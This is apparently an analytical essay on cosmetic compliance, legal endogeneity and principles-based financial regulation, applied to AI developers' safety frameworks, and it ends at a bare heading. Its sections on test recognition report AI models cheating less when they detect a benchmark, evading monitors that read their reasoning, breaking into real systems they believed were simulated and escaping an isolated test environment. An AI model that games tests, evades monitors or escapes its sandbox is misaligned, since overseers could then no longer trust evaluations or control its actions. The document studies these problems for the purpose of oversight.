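The American legal scholar Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that corporate ethics codes and compliance programmes may largely be "window-dressing". Such cosmetic compliance makes a company look respectable and reduces its legal liability, but doesn't change what its employees do.

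A related idea, ritualism, means going through the required motions while losing sight of their purpose. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) compared nursing home regulation in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that ritualism and gaming of the rules were greater obstacles to good care than open defiance. Suppose staff must turn a bedridden resident every two hours to prevent sores, and tick a box each time. A nurse could tick all four boxes at the end of an eight-hour shift without having turned the resident. In *Harmful consequences of bureaucratic rigour*, Sturmberg and Gainsford (2019) still complained that oversight of Australian homes focused on documents, to the detriment of residents' wellbeing.

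An outsider who sees only a tidy file can't tell which of several problems lies behind it. One restaurant owner may deliberately keep a fridge temperature log just to show the inspector. Another may sincerely want the temperatures checked, while the cooks fill in the whole week's log on Friday. At a third restaurant, a consultant may write a long hygiene plan to satisfy the inspector, and nobody uses it to look for dangers because everyone assumes the kitchen is already safe. Heavier fines might deter the dishonest owner, but they would do little for the sincere one, who doesn't know about the problem.

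### Why firms invest in documents

An official can read a safety framework in an afternoon, but finding out whether engineers follow it may take weeks of access to staff and records. Krawiec points out that firms can easily copy the outward signs of an effective compliance programme, while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether it works. Firms therefore have a reason to spend money on what overseers can see. Even honest firms may have to buy procedures that achieve little, because they would look negligent without them.

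Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones publish a good framework. A regulator who sees a good framework should raise the probability that the developer is careful only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose 40% of careful developers, but only 2% of careless ones, can show that they delayed a release because of a failed test. Proof of a delay raises the probability to 95%. The delay is better evidence because it costs money that a careless developer would rather not spend.

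Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes deter wrongdoing. Three large studies had tested the kind of programme that American sentencing guidelines reward, and none found a deterrent effect. In one, firms with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated safety violations. The researchers suspected that some firms were using the programmes as cover, though firms may also have set them up after getting caught. In another study, 57 employees of four large Canadian companies overwhelmingly said that their employer's ethics code had not changed their behaviour.

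### One set of standards, very different mines

Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 mines belonging to two Australian companies. They held 151 private interviews with miners and managers at the sites and ranked each company's mines by injury records and audit scores.

The leaders of one company, called Minerals Inc in the study, were sincere. About seven years earlier they had introduced common safety standards, backed by audits and a reporting database. The company's record improved and some of its mines won awards. But the worst of the five mines ranked performed twice as badly as the best, though the same standards applied to both.

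Workers at the three low-ranked mines deeply distrusted their managers. Some didn't report incidents for fear of getting "nailed for something", and some thought the procedures were there to protect management. The system also depended on deputies, the lowest-level managers, who had risen from the crews they supervised and worked beside them all day. Several deputies described how a supervisor had humiliated them for putting safety ahead of production.

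At the start of every shift and every new job, workers at a mine owned by the other company had to fill in a card analysing the dangers. Managers allowed no time for this and complained when it slowed production. Miners commonly took home a week's worth of cards and filled them in ahead of time, so an auditor who only counted cards might have found a perfect record.

More auditing may not solve this. Gunningham and Sinclair found that many middle managers resented audits and monitoring as a threat to their autonomy and responded with more ritualism. The best mines instead gave workers and site managers more say in safety. At one of them, the manager had earned trust partly by being willing to shut the mine at great expense to deal with a safety problem.

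The study can't establish that trust made the mines safer, since accidents also destroy trust. But if workers at low-trust mines reported fewer of their injuries, the true safety gap was wider than the ranking suggests.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the disaster, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

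The aircraft had a safety case, the type of document Britain requires for oil platforms. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In a passage from the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave said the safety case cost more than £400,000 and took nearly four years, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

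The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the safety case became what the review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, called a "tick-box" exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the crash.

The review also found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", without making the extent of this clear to the ministry. Haddon-Cave recommended that future safety cases be short, easy to understand and written in-house.

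An AI developer that has released many models without a disaster may make the same assumption. Its staff could then treat the safety report as the last piece of paperwork before a release they already consider safe.

### When formal systems change conduct

Formal systems can work well. Eight hospitals around the world introduced a World Health Organization checklist that makes surgical teams pause to confirm details such as the patient's identity. Researchers reported in 2009 that the death rate then fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

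The Canadian province of Ontario later pushed all its hospitals to use such checklists. A 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly all operations. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had chosen to take part and had prepared their staff, whereas some Ontario teams may only have ticked the boxes. Both studies compared results before and after checklists were introduced, without a randomised control group, so other differences may also explain why their results differed. Still, they suggest that a high completion rate is poor evidence that a procedure works.

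### What to ask an AI developer for

For each element of a safety framework, a reviewer could ask for records that the developer made while doing the work and evidence of a decision that changed because of that element.

| Element | Records to ask for | What would show that it bound a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Each threshold, with the date when the company set it | A model that the company placed above a threshold despite the cost |
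| Tests | A list of all tests, including abandoned ones, and random samples of raw results | A failed test that delayed a release or changed the model |
| Safeguards | Successful attacks and the repairs that followed | A release that waited until a repair worked |
| Security for model weights | Access logs and requests for exceptions | A senior employee whose request the company refused |
| Conditions for halting | Computing records and minutes of meetings | Training that stopped when the rule required it |
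| Internal oversight | The safety group's advice and management's replies | Advice against a release that management followed |
| Updates | Each version, and what the company knew about its models at the time | A proposal to loosen a rule that the company rejected |

OpenAI's two-week pause in training before it released GPT-6 Astra is the kind of evidence to look for. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a smaller example. SecureBio, an outside tester, got access to the model three weeks before its public release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so the change restored a second layer of protection.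 It is less clear whether the updated version would also refuse dangerous requests unlike those in the test.

Developers could fake this kind of evidence too. A company might blame safety tests for a delay caused by a shortage of chips. Reviewers should therefore choose for themselves which decisions to examine, read what staff wrote at the time and interview staff in private, because Gunningham and Sinclair learned about the safety cards from miners rather than from the cards themselves. Reviewers should also be suspicious of a file that records no missed deadlines and no refused requests for exceptions.

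### Late and thin safety reports

Developers have sometimes failed to produce even the documents on time. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental. The card that followed three weeks later had little detail and did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

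OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, which may well be true, but outsiders could not check.

Google and OpenAI both defended themselves by saying their model was of a kind that didn't need a report yet, or didn't need one at all. SB 53 has since limited this defense by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

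The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. A dated record of how staff understood the requirement before the release would help to show whether OpenAI was explaining the rule or changing it.

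A long, punctual report can also leave out something important. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 measured how often the model recognised tests but offered little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour. The post credits Anthropic with measuring the problem and acknowledging that it reduces confidence in the results.

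### When the model recognises the test

Even a sincere developer with thorough tests may misjudge a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

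Anthropic has faced the same problem since at least October 2025, when *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether recognising a test affected any of Mythos 5.2's concrete choices. It found such cases in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

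*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much this could matter. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

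Suppose a tester runs such a task 20 times. If the model cheats at the 34% rate, the chance of seeing no cheating is 0.66²⁰, or about 0.02%. If it recognises the test and cheats at the 7% rate, the chance rises to 0.93²⁰, or about 23%, even though the model cheats a third of the time elsewhere. But these rates come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

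A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Some of the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 had reasoned that their targets were simulated. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every test makes a model look safer than it is.

This also weakens some of the evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra, such as the bait test in which the model never attacked the security systems around it. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how that test related to the model's training. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should account for the model's awareness of tests.

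A reviewer could ask how often a model recognised each test and how it behaved when it did not. Records of the model's ordinary work would also help, since that work was not set up as a test. But people can read only a small part of those records, so developers rely on automated monitors for the rest. OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

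## Legal endogeneity: how firms come to define compliance

Companies would gain little from safety systems that exist only on paper if judges and officials always checked whether they worked. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges often don't check, and that over time they accept companies' own idea of compliance as the meaning of the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern.

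### How a grievance procedure became a defence

Edelman developed the theory from American employment law, where the process has four stages:

1. Congress passes an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't tell employers which policies or offices to set up.
2. Professionals interpret it. Personnel managers and lawyers, who want to keep their employer out of court, recommend visible measures such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure.
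3. Other employers copy these structures until they look like what any responsible employer does, whether or not they reduce discrimination.
4. Employers' lawyers cite the structures in court, and judges accept them as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate. Employers then have even more reason to adopt them.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the last stage in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure. A judge counted as deferring only if they used a structure as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked.

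In a 1984 case, an appeal court counted it against a dismissed worker that he hadn't used the company's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In a 2000 case, the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to the supervisor she was accusing. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

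Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tracked deference over time in the same sample. District court judges deferred in 20–30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In appeal courts, deference rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. These are shares of all opinions, so part of the rise may have occurred only because more employers had structures to cite.

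Judges were especially likely to defer when a case depended on the employer's intentions, which nobody can observe directly. This is worrying for AI because judges also can't observe whether a developer prevented a catastrophe.

Employees also did worse when judges deferred. Krieger and colleagues estimate that an employee with an even chance of winning at least something would have only a one-in-four chance if the judge deferred to one structure without examining it. By the same estimates, an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate.

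### Deserved deference and weak cases

The researchers recorded whether judges examined a structure, not whether it worked or whether the employer had discriminated, so some of the deference may have been deserved. If employers with grievance procedures discriminate less, a judge can reasonably give them some credit. But research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that many common structures, such as diversity training, did little for women and minorities. Plans with concrete goals that the employer would be held accountable for did increase the number of women and minority managers.

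The correlation with employers' victories doesn't show the direction of causation. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention its policies to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but two results suggest it doesn't fully explain the correlation. The correlation was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held in 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a discrimination case without a trial, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

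Neither result rules out weak cases as an explanation. An employee with little evidence will probably lose and may also fail to challenge the employer's policies, which gives the judge less reason to examine them. The study adjusted for factors including the type of claim and the employee's occupation, but did not directly measure how strong the evidence was.

Krieger and colleagues reply that the theory holds whatever the judges' real reasons were, because employers who read the opinions learn that having a policy helps them win.

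### From employment to privacy

The legal scholar Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found every stage of Edelman's process in privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products. Some duties, such as "privacy by design" (building privacy into products from the start), were so vague that professionals could largely decide what they meant. Clearer rules often concerned procedure, so software could generate a paper trail that took the place of real protection.

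Waldman adds that many of the professionals were working hard to protect consumers, but companies' interest in efficiency and lower legal risk worked against them. This evidence is strong on how companies turn a vague duty into a checklist, but weaker on how often courts and regulators then accept the checklist, because Waldman has no equivalent of Edelman's random sample.

Waldman's later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), argues that companies' routines have also shaped what people think privacy law should be. Individual rights and internal procedures now seem like the normal way to protect privacy, which makes other approaches harder to imagine. Safety frameworks could similarly lead lawmakers to stop considering AI rules that don't start from a document the developer wrote.

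### Open terms in AI law

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) concluded that AI policy was already subject to legal endogeneity. SB 53 and the EU Code came later, and both contain the kind of open-ended terms that start this process.

| Open term | Where it appears | Who mostly gives it meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Industry-consensus best practices" | SB 53, as something a framework must address | Developers, including through the Frontier Model Forum |
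| "Best practice" | EU Code | Developers, because the Code defines it by what they accept |
| "State of the art" | EU Code | Researchers, outside evaluators and developers |
| Capability thresholds | SB 53 | Each developer |
| Acceptable risk | EU Code | Each developer, which must justify its choice to the AI Office |

The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports on thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body that could give such advice more weight, since a developer could cite the body's standards as the industry's consensus.

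Companies built their compliance structures after employment statutes were passed, whereas frontier developers had frameworks two years before California required one. Publishing a framework is now part of the legal duty in California, so a judge there doesn't have to infer anything from its existence. Waldman had warned that lawmakers might write companies' structures into statutes and that judges might defer to them.

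OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how many decisions a developer makes in applying a single threshold. OpenAI divided High cybersecurity capability into three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating whole attacks and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and a score that would count as a warning. It also decided that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Outside organisations supplied some of the biology test questions, but OpenAI decided how to use the results.

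In those biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success so that refusals don't make the model look less capable than it is. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds the same rule in the system card for GPT-6 Astra and considers it defensible, but points out that readers could easily mistake this choice about which error to prefer for a technical detail. The choice is cautious, but if most developers counted refusals as failures instead, the less cautious method could become "best practice" under the Code's definition.

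Professionals also spread beliefs about what the law accepts. Even Martino Lena, who is critical of developers' discretion, writes that developers sign the Code to create a presumption of compliance. The EU's July 2026 amendment explicitly states that codes do not create one. If lawyers and officials come to share Lena's belief, signing could protect a company in practice even though it doesn't in law.

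The people who interpret these laws also move between the state and the companies. Thirteen people wrote the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out SB 53. One now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves make it easier for regulators and companies to settle on the same idea of good practice without anyone else challenging it. They don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and the state needs people who know the subject.

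### What did OpenAI's framework require?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows the advantage a firm gains from having written the rule. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first with High cybersecurity capability. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but couldn't rule it out.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. The Midas Project's complaint was instead about the model itself misbehaving. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the disputed safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

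OpenAI had set out its narrower reading of the "ambiguous" text in the safety report published with the model. Under that reading, only models that also have long-range autonomy need these safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But writing the framework gave OpenAI advantages in the argument. It could say what it had meant, which a company accused of breaking an ordinary statute can't do. It could publish its clarification on the day of the release, when critics could no longer affect the decision. It also judged whether the model met the clarified condition.

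Nolan reported that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI required safeguards for cybersecurity when it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but for autonomy only when the ability had been demonstrated. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

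A court wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way. But SB 53 doesn't tell them to, and courts are reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. The act's ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A vaguer framework makes it easier to defend a mistaken claim of compliance as reasonable.

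### How officials can take back the meaning

Ambiguity doesn't always favour companies. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes the AI Act's abstract requirements as a space where different groups can negotiate and contest what the law means. This lets regulators learn before they commit to a detailed rule. It works only if people outside the companies know enough to take part and have some power to disagree.

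Officials can offer their own interpretation of a rule, as the European Commission did in its report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026. Commitment 8 requires developers to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report interprets these duties in light of their wording, their purpose, the surrounding law and the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. It also draws on good practice in other safety-critical industries, so the meaning of the duties does not come only from what AI developers already do.

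However, the report only makes recommendations, and only the EU's courts can settle what EU law means. It also covers who does which job at a developer, but not how much risk is acceptable. Its most detailed part is a checklist for assigning responsibilities. If the AI Office checked only that every job had a name beside it, the checklist could become another substitute for safety. To avoid this, officials would have to ask whether the people named can actually stop a release.

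State officials in the US have also judged a developer's safeguards for themselves. In a multistate letter of 4 August 2026, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated, and added, "It was not." The officials asked whether the safeguard had worked, which is the opposite of deference. This was easier than usual, though, because the models had already escaped.

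Courts can reject an entire industry's practice. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeal court held a tugboat's owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tug had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court held that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI regulator could similarly decide that every developer's testing was inadequate.

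Legislators can also replace vague terms with specific duties. California must review SB 53 every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Each review gives the state a chance to make such changes, but companies will lobby over the new wording too, so a review doesn't guarantee that officials will choose the meaning.

Martino Lena proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life cycle at which developers make value judgements. Each developer would have to say what it decided at each point and why. The office could then compare developers and challenge those whose decisions differed from the rest, but without its own view of what they should decide, it would not notice when they were all wrong.

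### What would show that the process has taken hold

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there are few decisions to study. Once there are more, researchers could repeat Edelman's method by recording whether officials examined a developer's safeguards or merely noted that it had a framework, a safety committee and an outside assessor. If a growing share of decisions merely noted these structures, that would suggest legal endogeneity had reached its last stage.

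Independent testers could check whether officials were right to defer to developers by re-examining a random sample of the models officials had accepted. If the models accepted without scrutiny failed about as rarely as the ones officials had scrutinized, the deference would have been justified.

Timing would give some evidence about the direction of influence. If several developers shortened their tests and officials later accepted shorter tests, without new research showing that they work as well, that would suggest the industry was changing the legal standard. If officials changed their guidance first and developers followed, the influence would probably run the other way. Decisions against a developer that had followed common practice would also be evidence against Edelman's theory.

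If a court ever decides a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, its reasons will show better than the result whether it deferred to the developer. A judge could rule for the developer without deferring to it, after examining the autonomy tests and what staff had understood the framework to mean. But if the judge ruled that way because the developer's own safety committee had approved the release, that would be the kind of deference Edelman found in the employment cases.

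## Principles-based financial regulation before 2008

Some regulators have chosen broad wording on purpose, even though vague wording can let companies shape what a law means. In principles-based regulation, the regulator sets broad standards of conduct and leaves each firm to work out what they require. For example, a food regulator might tell restaurants to "serve safe food" instead of telling them to "keep the fridge at or below five degrees". The best-known principles-based regulator was Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw banks, insurers and brokers from 2001 to 2013. Its approach lost most of its admirers in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

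### What the FSA did

The FSA had eleven principles, which required firms, for example, to act with due skill, care and diligence and to treat customers fairly. A rulebook of several thousand pages filled in some of the detail, but the FSA could also punish a firm that had broken a principle but no specific rule. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how five Citigroup traders in London sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No rule banned this, because nobody had foreseen it. The FSA relied on two principles to fine Citigroup £4 million and make it give up nearly £10 million in profit.

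The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct, went out of date quickly, confused senior managers and encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules instead of the spirit. It therefore relied heavily on senior managers. Black (2010) explains in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that supervisors of large banks checked whether procedures and reporting lines were in place, but left business strategy to the bank. When the FSA vetted people for senior posts, it mainly checked for criminal convictions, even for driving offences, and gave much less attention to whether they could do the job.

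Politicians encouraged this restraint. London was competing with New York for financial business, and Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told MPs that all the political pressure had been for a lighter touch.

### Seven paradoxes

Black's 2008 paper describes seven ways principles can work against their purpose. One is that a generally worded principle can operate as a precise rule in practice. The rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, didn't specify what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10%. Insiders knew this, but a newcomer who read only the rules would not.

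Principles can make communication worse, even though they should be easier to understand than detailed rules. The FSA explained what it meant by treating customers fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff pored over each speech for hints of a change. Lawyers had a further difficulty because the FSA reasoned from a rule's purpose and, unlike a court, didn't necessarily follow its own earlier decisions.

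Firms may also not use the freedom that principles give them, because a firm that doesn't know what the regulator will accept is safer being cautious or copying other firms. The fairness initiative created a market for consultants, who sold broadly similar systems to many firms, much as personnel managers had spread grievance procedures among American employers.

Firms demand detailed rules most strongly when a regulator enforces its principles. A regulator must punish some breaches or nobody will take the principles seriously. But if it punishes every honest misreading, firms will insist on detailed rules to protect themselves, and the regime becomes the rulebook it was meant to replace. After firms had mis-sold personal pensions for years, the FSA's predecessor used broad duties, such as giving suitable advice, to make them review their past sales. Firms complained that it was changing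 the rules retrospectively. The regulator had enough political support to persist, but one with less support might have given in.

Principles-based regulation can strengthen a firm's compliance department or overload it. Compliance staff who had been working through checklists now had to make difficult judgements, sometimes for a board that didn't want to hear them. In a survey by PwC, 30% of financial institutions said their board's incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle.

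Black's ethical paradox is that principles encourage firms to ask what is right but may lead them to ask what they can get away with. Because a firm can't be sure how the regulator will interpret a principle, it comes to treat compliance as risk management, and breaking the principle becomes an option to weigh against its consequences. The consultancy Deloitte advised firms to weigh the cost of complying against the risk of falling short.

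The last paradox is that principles-based regulation depends on trust, which principles can help grow but can't create. A firm must trust the regulator not to punish a reasonable interpretation, and the regulator must trust the firm to pursue the principle's purpose. After the crisis the FSA stopped trusting banks to choose competent managers. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles", and from October 2008 to January 2010 the FSA interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts and rejected 25.

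Black doesn't think detailed rules would avoid most of these problems. For example, a precise rule can make it easier for a compliance officer to say no, but a weak compliance department will struggle under either detailed rules or principles.

### The supervision of Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets, whereas most of its rivals had large deposits from savers. In August 2007 those markets stopped lending. On 14 September, customers began queuing to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

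The FSA's internal auditors then examined its supervision of Northern Rock. Moore (2008) reports in *The blame game* that supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. None took place in 2005 and only one in 2006. Five were held on a single day, and two were telephone calls. Moore compares this with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. Until February 2007, the teams responsible for Northern Rock worked mainly on insurance companies.

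The FSA also lengthened the gap between its major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The panel that assessed the bank's risks received no serious financial analysis, because the FSA's procedures didn't require any. Such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's rapid growth, narrow margins and dependence on markets. Black adds that the FSA as a whole assumed far more monitoring was happening than was the case.

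The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* called Northern Rock's directors the "principal authors" of its difficulties, but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. Sants acknowledged that the supervision had been unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Langton (2008), *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation on the day it published the audit's findings (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*).

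### How a bank's model sets its own limit

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer. Regulators require a minimum amount, which limits how much the bank can lend. Under Basel II, an international agreement that banks began applying in 2007, a bank with its regulator's approval could use its own estimates of risk to calculate that minimum. For ordinary mortgages, the calculation was essentially

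capital = *A* × *l* × (*d*\* − *d*)

Here *A* is the amount lent, *l* is the share of a loan that the bank loses when a borrower defaults, and *d* is the average yearly default rate. The Basel formula converts *d* into *d*\*, the default rate to expect in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. Regulators wrote the formula, but the bank supplied *l* and *d*.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of mortgages and £2 billion of capital.

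| The bank's estimates | *d*\* from the formula | Capital required | Mortgages that £2 billion would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l* = 20%, *d* = 1% | 11.0% | £2.0 billion | £100 billion |
| *l* = 10%, *d* = 1% | 11.0% | £1.0 billion | £200 billion |
| *l* = 10%, *d* = 0.5% | 6.7% | £0.6 billion | about £320 billion |

The mortgages are equally risky in every row. If the bank halves both estimates, it can lend more than three times as much on the same capital or pay some of the capital out to shareholders. Basel II restrained this a little with a 10% floor on *l* for mortgages and temporary limits on how far a bank's total requirement could fall.

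The FSA approved Northern Rock's capital model under Basel II on 29 June 2007. In results quoted by the blog post *Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), the bank told shareholders that Basel II had enabled it to raise its interim dividend by 30%. The run began eleven weeks after the approval. But Northern Rock failed because it couldn't borrow, not because its mortgages had gone bad, so its capital model was at most a small part of the cause.

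An American programme is a better test of letting firms calculate their own limits. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed large investment banks to calculate capital with their own models if they let it supervise their whole corporate group. Five joined, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Their models estimated trading losses largely from past price movements, so a few calm years made the same positions look safer.

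The SEC's inspector general later found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's requirements for capital and ready cash when it collapsed in March 2008. SEC officials had noticed warning signs, including the bank's concentration in mortgage securities, but had not made the bank cut back. Lehman went bankrupt that September, and the SEC's chairman closed the programme, concluding that voluntary regulation doesn't work. The programme can't explain all of the banks' borrowing, since several had borrowed about as heavily in the late 1990s.

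In a later report, *Banking Crisis*, the Treasury Committee judged that the Basel capital rules had not worked and had arguably made things worse by distracting leading experts. It supported adding a leverage ratio, which sets required capital as a share of everything the bank owns, regardless of what its model estimates. A leverage ratio of 3% would require £3 billion of capital in every row of the table.

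### Principles, supervision and beliefs

Firms under very specific rules also failed, which weakens the case that principles caused the British failures. American law set minimum capital for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at 2.5% of most of their assets, and they had their own regulator. They still met the legal minimum shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The Basel rules on banks' models were also highly detailed. Black describes the crisis as a global experiment in which every regulatory technique failed at least once.

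Principles-based regulation can also involve close supervision. While the FSA left large banks' strategies alone, it intensively enforced the principle of treating customers fairly in the retail market. Firms had to show that they treated customers fairly, from product design to complaint handling, and had to test their own sales staff with mystery shoppers. Black suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was "not principles based enough", because it never applied this approach to the soundness of banks.

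Principles-based regulation probably made it harder for the FSA to stop Northern Rock from relying so heavily on market funding. Even an inexperienced supervisor could have enforced a fixed limit on such funding, whereas a duty to manage risk properly left room for argument. But the FSA would have set a limit only if it had considered market funding dangerous enough to need one.

Weak supervision explains more of what went wrong at Northern Rock, but more frequent meetings with supervisors would not have been enough. Supervisors met most often with the country's largest banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which still needed a government rescue in 2008. In its report on RBS's failure, the FSA blamed bad management decisions, deficient global rules and supervisors who had not challenged the bank enough.

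Supervisors had little reason to challenge a bank's view of its own risks if they believed that markets corrected themselves and that managers were the best judges of those risks. Turner told MPs that these beliefs had shaped regulation in Britain and elsewhere. The *Turner Review*, which he published in March 2009, also criticised the industry's trust in mathematical models built on short runs of data from good years. These mistaken beliefs seem to have been the most important of the three causes, because they affected how banks built models, what regulators put in the rules and which questions supervisors asked.

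Canada offers some support for this view. Its banking regulator also favoured principles, but it combined them with a fixed cap on banks' total assets relative to capital, and no Canadian bank failed in the crisis. Canada's more cautious mortgage market also helped, so the cap is only part of the explanation.

The FSA's response fits the same diagnosis. It kept its eleven principles but increased its supervisory staff by 30%, brought economists into the planning for large banks, and started questioning those banks' business models.

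### Developers who grade their own tests

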